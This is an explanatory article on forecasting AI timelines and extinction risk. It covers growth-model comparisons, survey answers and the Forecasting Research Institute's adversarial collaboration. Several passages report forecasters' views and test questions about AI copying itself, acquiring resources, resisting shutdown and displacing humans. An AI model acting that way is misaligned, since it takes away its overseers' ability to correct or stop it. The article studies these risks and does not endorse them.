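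The case for using long-range forecasts anyway is that people have to make decisions before anyone can validate the forecasts. A reader replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to limit people's freedom, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader thought policies should also work if the risk is high. Better forecasting data wouldn't settle that part of the dispute, which is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

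In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy uses both groups' forecasts to study whether the dangers of new technology could outweigh the benefits of science, while warning that the forecasts may be wrong. Karger and colleagues think these methods could inform important debates, but accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute has kept producing such estimates, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard where several AI models forecast catastrophic risks.

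When the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction. 2030 is still far from 2100, but the most and least worried participants may have disagreed more about 2030 than about 2024, which would make the test more likely to find a difference.

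## What growth models make of the compute and spending forecasts

One way to test the long-range forecasts before 2030 is to use a model to convert the participants' computing forecasts into a date for transformative AI, then compare it with the dates they predicted directly. People who expect computation to stay expensive, and companies to spend little on it, have a reason to expect powerful AI late. If that was the participants' main reason, the dates should roughly match.

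In 2023, Hadshar made this comparison with two models, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Each model compares the number of operations needed to train a transformative AI with the effective computation that a developer can afford in a given year:

effective computation = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and rises as researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. With the superforecasters' medians for 2024, a developer could afford $35 million × 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. In the model, transformative AI arrives once a developer can afford more operations than are required.

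The organisers asked participants only about what developers could afford, not about how much computation transformative AI would require, so Hadshar kept each model's own assumption about that requirement.

### From forecasts to growth rates

Participants forecast spending in particular years, whereas the models need growth rates. The superforecasters' median rises from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, so the doubling time is

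26 years × ln 2 ÷ ln(300 ÷ 35) ≈ 8.4 years.

That is growth of 8.6% a year. Cotra had assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimate the training requirement from how well a language model can imitate people. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls in a regular way as developers make models larger and train them on more text:

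loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experimental results. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because human writing is never fully predictable.

The excess over E is the average evidence per token, in log-odds, that a machine rather than a person produced the text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 99% sure needs log-odds of ln 99, or about 4.6. If the excess is 0.02, an ideal judge needs roughly 4.6 ÷ 0.02 = 230 tokens. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so they need more text. One who needs 50 times as much would have to read about 11,500 tokens, the length of two scientific papers.

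Barnett and Besiroglu argue that an AI whose long outputs are indistinguishable from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. Their formula gives the computation needed to make the outputs indistinguishable. This is an upper bound on the computation needed for competence, because an AI can be competent without resembling a person, just as a program can play excellent Go in an obviously inhuman style.

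Epoch AI lowered this requirement somewhat, because it was an upper bound, and then used it in a simulation. Each of the simulation's many runs draws a random value for every uncertain input. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which developers can afford it by then. One input is how many times slower human judges are than ideal ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is 53, with a 15% chance of less than 10 and a 15% chance of more than 290, and it calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

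Hadshar replaced three of Epoch AI's inputs with the tournament's forecasts and averaged five runs of the simulation. Hadshar kept Epoch AI's price of computation because the tournament's question about prices didn't match the model's input. The forecasters' ranges below run from their median 5th percentile to their median 95th, and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | All experts' | Superforecasters' |
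|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run | $60m (2023) | $60m (2024) | $35m (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 5.7–19.5% | 6.4–11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.2–1.6× |
| **Median arrival of transformative AI** | **2036** | **2052** | **2065** |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

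Growth in spending affects the result most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly matters because, at the middle of Epoch AI's range, spending grows from $35 million to $60 million in about a year, whereas a difference in growth rates compounds for decades.

The forecasters' ranges for growth in spending are probably too narrow. Hadshar's upper figure for superforecasters, 11% a year, is the growth rate between their 95th percentile for 2024 and their 95th percentile for 2050. If spending started at their median for 2024 and reached their 95th percentile by 2050, it would grow by about 14% a year, which is still far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

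A bigger doubt concerns efficiency. Participants forecast the efficiency of image classification on ImageNet only up to 2030, but the simulation applies their growth rate to AI in general for decades afterwards. If algorithms became 1.4 times as efficient each year, they would be several million times as efficient by 2070, before the simulation's limit on such gains reduces the total. Many participants might have rejected that extrapolation, since some expected work on ImageNet efficiency to stop.

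The probabilities may also be slightly too high. Three days after Hadshar published them, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low training requirements in a small percentage of simulations.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra developed the earlier model while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the training requirement by analogy with the human brain. Epoch AI gives the medians and weights for the six analogies, or anchors. Three of the anchors are brain-sized networks, which differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the AI better or worse.

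| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

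The remaining 10% allows for a requirement much higher than the anchors imply. The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise the model for having many free variables and no intermediate milestones that could test it.

To estimate what developers could afford, Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025 and asked how much a company would pay for a transformative AI. She thought a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final run. She capped spending on one run at 1% of the largest economy's output, a figure she chose after looking at the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

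The superforecasters' median forecasts for spending were much lower than Cotra's, and they expected the price of computation to fall more slowly, halving every 4.1 years rather than every 2.5. Part of the gap on prices arises because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get and for designs specialised for AI. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms. They predicted that the amount of computation needed would halve every 1.6 years, compared with every 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's forecast.

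Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model lowered the probability of affordable transformative AI from 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. The most aggressive expert inputs gave 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%. Hadshar's two posts give different median dates for the superforecasters, about 2080 and about 2090. Interpolating between the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 puts the median near 2088, so 2090 is probably the better figure.

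### What the forecasters themselves said

In the postmortem survey, participants gave much lower probabilities for powerful AI by 2070 than either model produces from their forecasts.

| Probability by 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, Direct Approach | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI, Cotra's model | 35% | – |
| AGI, as stated | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI, as stated | 3.75% | 16% |

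(One line in Hadshar's post on the Direct Approach gives 35% and 46% for that model, which contradicts the post's own tables. The 35% matches Cotra's model, so perhaps it came from the earlier analysis.)

The gap remained when Hadshar used only tournament forecasts from people who had also answered the survey. The Direct Approach then gave 54% and 64%.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. In both models, transformative AI is AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it arrives as soon as a developer can afford to train it. In the survey, transformative AI arrives only when world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. Someone could expect developers to train such an AI in 2060 and still doubt that the economy would ever grow that fast.

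The survey's definition of AGI, which set no threshold for economic growth, is closer to what the models measure. But the superforecasters' 13% is still only about a quarter of the Direct Approach's 53%. The gap is harder to explain because Cotra thought her model would underestimate the probability over periods this long. She thought researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

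Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%, a change of 1.0 in log-odds. Going from 53% to the superforecasters' stated 3.75% is a further change of 3.4. By this rough calculation, their forecasts of spending and efficiency account for less than a quarter of the gap between Epoch AI's extrapolation and their stated probability. For all experts, the share is about a fifth. If the stated probability of AGI is used instead of that of transformative AI, the shares are about a third for superforecasters and a quarter for all experts.

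The computing forecasts explain somewhat more of the disagreement between the groups. Given each group's forecasts, the Direct Approach produces probabilities of transformative AI that differ by 0.5 in log-odds, while the probabilities the groups stated differ by 1.6. If the simulation is right about how computing affects the date of transformative AI, different expectations about spending and efficiency could account for about a third of the disagreement.

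The dates from the Direct Approach agree surprisingly well with participants' forecasts during the tournament. For superforecasters, its median of 2065 falls between their median for "advanced AI" (2060) and the year when their probability that Bostrom would affirm general AI passes 50% (about 2077). For all experts, its median of 2052 falls between the corresponding dates of 2046 and about 2056. This may be luck, since the three definitions differ, but it suggests that participants' computing forecasts fit their tournament forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and conflict mainly with their survey answers.

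Those answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain such large differences. Some people may have agreed with the general sentiment of the statement but been more cautious when they had to enter a number. Because the survey has similar contradictions on transformative AI and economic growth, it would be unwise to treat 3.75% or 16% as precise beliefs.

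### How much the training requirement matters

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI researcher who had been baffled by the spending forecasts, objected that the comparison left out the training requirement, which affects the result of Cotra's model more than any other input and is also the most subjective. Kokotajlo said that replacing Cotra's requirement with a more reasonable one, and changing nothing else, gave a median of about 2030. An even more extreme requirement than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. Since participants had not studied the requirement, Kokotajlo considered the comparison only practice for the real question.

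Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that the other inputs were negligible only for someone who shared Kokotajlo's view of it. For someone who accepted Cotra's requirement, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar had no settled view of the requirement, and conceded that the comparison was basically an exercise for people without one.

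Both points are right, because the inputs interact. A mistake about how much computation is required shifts the forecast by more years when growth is slower. Leaving aside algorithmic progress, affordable computation grows tenfold about every 4 years at Cotra's growth rates and about every 9 years at the superforecasters'. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than expected, the delay is about 12 years at Cotra's rates and 27 at the superforecasters'.

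Another reader in the exchange pointed out that forecasters who accepted Kokotajlo's requirement would probably also have forecast higher spending. Companies will pay far more for a training run if they think it could produce a transformative AI. Low spending forecasts may therefore have resulted partly from expecting powerful AI late. Using them in a model with a lower requirement combines beliefs that few people would hold together.

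Under either model's training requirement, participants' computing forecasts alone could not justify their survey answers. Participants must have thought that transformative AI needed far more computation than either model requires, that computation wouldn't be enough without new ideas, or that even very capable AI wouldn't transform the economy. In many of their team rationales, they wrote that making existing systems larger would not suffice, which favours the second explanation.

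### Algorithmic progress since the tournament

Later evidence suggests that both groups expected algorithms to improve too slowly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, that puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold in Cotra's model. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years implies about 1.54-fold a year. Over ten years, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 76, while threefold annual progress would multiply it by about 59,000.

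The superforecasters were at least closer than Cotra, who had started from similar evidence. Research on ImageNet showed that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow, well-defined task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that progress was actually much faster at the frontier, since matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. The tournament's question about ImageNet therefore probably led participants towards low figures, even if they understood the trend well.

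Crox estimated that effective computation was growing 10.7-fold a year and that Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. The superforecasters' three growth rates multiply to about twofold a year. Their rates for prices and spending cover 2024 to 2050, so growth could still slow enough to bring the long-run average down. But five years of growth would multiply effective computation by about 140,000 at the 10.7-fold rate, compared with about 30 at the twofold rate. Epoch AI's inputs extend past trends, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat simple trend extrapolation, which is another reason to prefer those inputs.

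Assuming faster growth makes the models forecast advanced AI much sooner. When Crox put Epoch AI's data into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's model also includes a feedback loop that Cotra's model and the Direct Approach leave out. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how quickly AI could take them over and speed up further progress. Epoch AI raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress in October 2023. After these and several other revisions, the Direct Approach's default median for transformative AI is 2029, with an 85% chance by 2050.

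More accurate computing forecasts would therefore have made the survey answers even harder to explain. If a superforecaster had foreseen the growth in spending and efficiency and still given transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75% chance, they would have needed stronger doubts about the training requirement or about such AI's effect on the economy.

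## Whether assuming advanced AI closes the extinction gap

If superforecasters gave low extinction estimates only because they doubted powerful AI would arrive in time, they should agree with AI experts once both groups assume it does. The organisers tested this in the postmortem survey by asking about extinction assuming that AGI, or transformative AI, had arrived by 2070.

Hadshar compares the answers with the same respondents' tournament forecasts of AI extinction. These respondents had been slightly less worried than participants as a whole.

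| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Gap ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |

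When forecasters assumed AGI, the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction rose more than fourfold and the experts' rose threefold. The experts' estimate was still 6 times the superforecasters', down from 9 times, and the gap in percentage points nearly tripled. The superforecasters' estimate assuming AGI was half the experts' estimate without that assumption.

Extending the date from 2100 to 2200 narrowed the gap more than assuming AGI did. The later date tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the experts' by only a sixth. On a logarithmic scale, assuming AGI closed 18% of the original gap, and extending the date closed another 43%. This suggests that many superforecasters thought AGI could be deadly but would take a long time to become so. Part of the effect may be unrelated to AI, because the extra century also allows more time for nuclear war and pandemics.

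The rise from 0.225% to 1% is also hard to interpret because the survey question didn't specify the cause of extinction. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, the same as their survey answer assuming AGI. The figure for experts in all fields was 6%, which also matches the AI experts' survey answer. Someone who took the survey question literally could have given an answer that hardly depended on AGI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, since the premise was about AI, but the answers don't show how many did.

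### Splitting the gap in two

The survey also makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap comes from beliefs about whether AGI will arrive. A consistent forecaster's probability of extinction is

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI).

The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13%, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. The first term is then 13% × 1% = 0.13% for superforecasters and 20% × 6% = 1.2% for experts. The experts' product is 9.2 times as large, and that ratio splits into two factors:

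1.2 ÷ 0.13 = (20 ÷ 13) × (6 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.54 × 6.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, 0.43 + 1.79 = 2.22. Disagreement about the arrival of advanced AI accounts for 0.43 ÷ 2.22, or about a fifth, of the gap, and disagreement about what happens afterward accounts for the rest. Replacing the AI experts' 20% with the 25% that all experts gave raises the share due to arrival only to about a quarter.

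Swapping the groups' numbers leads to the same conclusion. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% for AGI but kept their own 1% for extinction given AGI, the product of the two would rise from 0.13% to 0.2%. If they instead kept their own 13% for AGI and adopted the experts' 6% for extinction given AGI, it would rise to 0.78%.

The result is very different for transformative AI. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% probability of arriving by 2070, and experts gave it 15%. Multiplying these by the conditional extinction probabilities of 1% and 3% gives 0.038% and 0.45%, a ratio of 11.8. The groups differ by a factor of 3.9 on arrival and 3 on extinction given arrival, so arrival accounts for 56% of the gap on a log scale.

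The AGI version is more trustworthy for two reasons. First, its products account for about 60% of each group's tournament forecast for AI extinction, while those for transformative AI account for only 17% of the superforecasters' forecast and 23% of the experts'. Both groups evidently thought AI could kill everyone without first causing an economic boom. Second, the arrival probabilities for transformative AI are shaky. The respondents gave lower answers, 3% and 5%, when asked about explosive growth by 2100, and using those would cut the share attributed to arrival to about a third.

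### Why the split is rough

Multiplying medians can give a badly wrong result. Suppose three forecasters give AGI probabilities of 5%, 10% and 60%, and give extinction after AGI probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0.5%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, and their product is 0.1%. But the forecasters' individual products are 1%, 0.1% and 0.3%, which have a median of 0.3%. Multiplying each respondent's two answers before taking a median would avoid this problem.

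Respondents also had no incentive to be accurate. Only 23 AI experts gave conditional estimates, so replacing a few of them could easily have changed the 6% to 3% or 10%.

The calculation also leaves out the formula's second term, which covers AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 and any danger from weaker AI. Subtracting the products from the tournament forecasts leaves about 0.1% for superforecasters and 0.8% for experts, roughly 40% of each group's total. The survey data are not enough to determine how much of that remainder reflects beliefs about AGI's arrival and how much reflects beliefs about its consequences.

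The most serious problem is that people may imagine different systems when they assume "AGI by 2070." The definition covers everything from cheap AI that only matches human workers to AI far beyond any human. Someone who expects AGI late probably imagines a system that is new in 2070, while someone who expects it early may imagine one that has improved for decades by then.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI, once built, has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, but one imagines it arriving in 2065 and the other in 2040. Their estimates of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI is built, are then 3.4% and 5.8%. The difference in timing alone makes the second estimate 1.7 times the first. Some of the sixfold gap that remains after assuming AGI may therefore come from disagreement about timing and capability.

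### A second attempt at persuasion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement further through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants spent eight weeks on AI alone (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, whom the organisers chose from the tournament. All had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and written good rationales. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, recommended many of this concerned group.

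The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

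The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to governments' growing interest in AI risk rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

The final ratio of 167 is much larger than the tournament's because the organisers recruited people for their disagreement, so it doesn't measure how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. The collaboration is more useful for testing a common complaint about the tournament, that participants hadn't engaged with the best arguments. In a closing survey, each group summarised the other's case much as the other group did. They may not have fully understood the arguments they summarised, but after dozens of hours per person, lack of exposure is no longer a good explanation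 for the disagreement.

The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not just whether it would kill everyone. Their median probabilities of AI causing the deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

### What could be settled by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

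To measure how informative a question is, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how much someone expects to learn from its answer. Let p be the person's current probability of catastrophe, p₁ their probability if the event happens, p₀ their probability if it doesn't, and c the chance that it happens. Then

expected information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(a, b) = a × ln(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)).

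D is zero when the answer changes nothing and grows as the two probabilities move apart. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone assigns a 20% chance to catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The expected information from the question is about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would provide 0.50, so the question provides about 2% of that.

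Most questions were less informative than that. The most informative question for each individual supplied a median of 5% of the oracle's information in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. A representative pair started 22.7 percentage points apart, with the sceptic at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If the testers found these abilities, the pair would be about 30.3 points apart. If not, they would be 19.2 points apart. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected difference is

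0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, perhaps because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the case in which testing finds no alarming abilities and the concerned participant's estimate falls slightly. If testing did find such abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay at 25%, partly because some thought that catching the abilities in a test would be reassuring.

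Many questions about ordinary AI progress had little effect on forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, slightly above the concerned group's 65%. Learning whether this happened would not change the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe. Average US economic growth of at least 4% a year through 2030 would not change either group's median estimate.

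A low figure for expected agreement means that participants didn't expect evidence before 2030 to settle the dispute, though it still could. The sceptics' expectations are partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers also asked about each event separately, and several alarming events together might change people's minds far more than any one of them.

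The conditional forecasts were unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two increasingly destructive AI disasters, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%. The median was 17% after about an hour on a version with the same thresholds. The sceptics gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies, and later a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five. The survey's conditional answers, which respondents gave without discussion, are probably no more stable.

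### Agreement about powerful AI and the next thousand years

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. If this is the right test of capability, beliefs about whether AI will reach it explain none of the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts of 0.12% and 20%.

The groups disagreed enormously about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Sceptics gave several reasons why AI could outperform people at nearly all mental work without taking over:

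- a long tail of important tasks might still need people;
- robots might lag far behind software;
- AI might run out of useful training data;
- people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The groups' overall levels of worry were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The organisers asked about bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being, whether caused by misaligned AI, accidents or misuse.

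| At least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises these answers as a 30% chance of a bad outcome according to the sceptics and 40% according to the concerned group. The sceptics' total may be understated, since their medians for the three periods add up to about 40%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, whereas the sceptics put most of theirs after 2200. Similarly, in the postmortem survey, the superforecasters' extinction estimates rose much more than the experts' when the date moved to 2200.

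The table is weaker evidence about extinction because the outcomes it covers include much milder ones. The sceptics' median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, and the concerned group's was 12%. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. A sceptic could think something bad is likely over a thousand years and still think AI would almost never kill everyone. A reader of the institute's post made a related point from the concerned side, estimating that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

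### Two ways to read the evidence

One reading is that beliefs about capability do drive the risk estimates, but "AGI" is too low a threshold to show it. People who expect AI to match human workers and then improve slowly have little reason to fear it this century, while those who expect it to become vastly superhuman within a few years have much more. The 405-year gap over when AI will displace humans fits this reading, as does the narrowing of the survey's gap by 2200. The sceptics' arguments about robots and hard-to-automate tasks are also claims about capability, although the survey's calculation counts their effect as part of the risk after AGI.

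The other reading is that the groups disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead it to kill people. The concerned group thought that almost any goal would give a powerful AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it demonstrated. They also thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, whereas the concerned group thought that a long series would have to go right for it to survive.

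The collaboration's forecasts about economic growth offer some support for both readings. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that world output would pass 115% of its previous peak in some year by 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%. Every sceptic's forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group. If such growth happened, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.5%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 26%. By the method used on the survey, about 44% of the overall gap in catastrophe forecasts comes from disagreement about whether such growth will happen. But the groups' forecasts would still differ 52-fold if both accepted that it had happened.

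Participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no change. Some argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people could control very capable AI. This may explain why AI experts in the postmortem survey put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6% after AGI but 3% after transformative AI, which was described to them only as a year of extraordinary growth.

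The second reading fits better if "capability" means matching or beating people at most cognitive work by a certain date. Beliefs about whether AI will reach that level by then explain between none and about a quarter of the gap. If "capability" also includes how quickly AI moves beyond that level and gains power in the physical world, beliefs about it could explain much more. The survey had no question about this, and the collaboration's closest question, about AI displacing humans, combines what AI could do with what people would let it do.

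### Whose expertise matters after AGI arrives

AI researchers have an obvious advantage in judging when AI will reach a certain level, but it is less clear that they have one in judging whether it would then kill everyone. One commenter on the tournament's results argued that a forecast of AI extinction is partly a geopolitical forecast, because extinction would require humanity to lose some kind of struggle. Being an expert in building language models doesn't make someone an expert in war, weapons or how governments react to threats. The commenter thought superforecasters knew more about these subjects, and pointed out that they had beaten intelligence analysts at geopolitical forecasting.

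This argument applies to the larger part of the disagreement. In the AGI version of the calculation, the groups' forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 on whether AGI arrives, where AI expertise should help most, and by a factor of 6 on whether extinction follows. If superforecasters are better judges of the second question, their 1% deserves more weight than the experts' 6%, even from someone who trusts the experts' 20% for AGI. Combining the experts' 20% with the superforecasters' 1% would give 0.2%, close to the superforecasters' own tournament forecast.

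But whether an AI system would try to harm people at all is a technical question that depends on how its developers train it and what goals it acquires. AI experts should know more about that, although nobody has a track record with systems more capable than people. Another commenter objected that geopolitical forecasters can draw on familiar history and clear comparisons, while forecasters of advanced AI have few past cases. A struggle with a superhuman AI might also have little in common with a war between states.

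The superforecasters' record on geopolitical questions also comes mostly from short-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues note that questions in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters stayed open for an average of 214 days, far shorter than the decades over which governments might have to respond to dangerous AI.

Superforecasters' geopolitical skill should count directly on one of the collaboration's questions, which asked whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would officially declare war on each other by 2030 and remain at war for at least a year. The concerned group gave this an 11.5% chance, and the sceptics gave it 2%. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was 40% if such a war happened and 18.9% if it didn't. The weighted average of those figures is 21.3% using the concerned group's own probability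 of war and 19.3% using the sceptics'. Deferring to the sceptics about war between major powers would therefore lower the concerned group's estimate by only about two percentage points.

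## Whether other forecasting exercises show the same pattern

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. Superforecasters also saw much less risk from AI. Other exercises can help show whether generalist forecasters usually underestimate progress by more than specialists do, and whether people who expect faster progress usually see more risk. Few of them collected enough data to answer both questions.

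### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had built the MATH benchmark, set up the earlier contest in which forecasters badly underestimated AI scores on MATH and MMLU. In August 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Ajeya and Piper call them superforecasters, but Hypermind recruited them, not Good Judgment. The four benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video recognition test, and a test of classifying images subtly altered to fool the AI.

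| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, almost four years away, but AI came within two points of that score in under a year.

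Low pay and a software limit may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

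The contest provides no evidence that specialists would have done better. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did, and was surprised that they predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off, but nobody had asked such researchers in advance.

A later survey makes that suspicion more believable. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date in December 2024 of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. So the tournament's AI experts may have come closer on benchmarks because many of them worked on the risks of advanced AI, and such people may expect faster progress than AI researchers in general.

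On the altered images, AI improved more slowly than the forecasters expected, but the contest had no separate group of specialists to compare.

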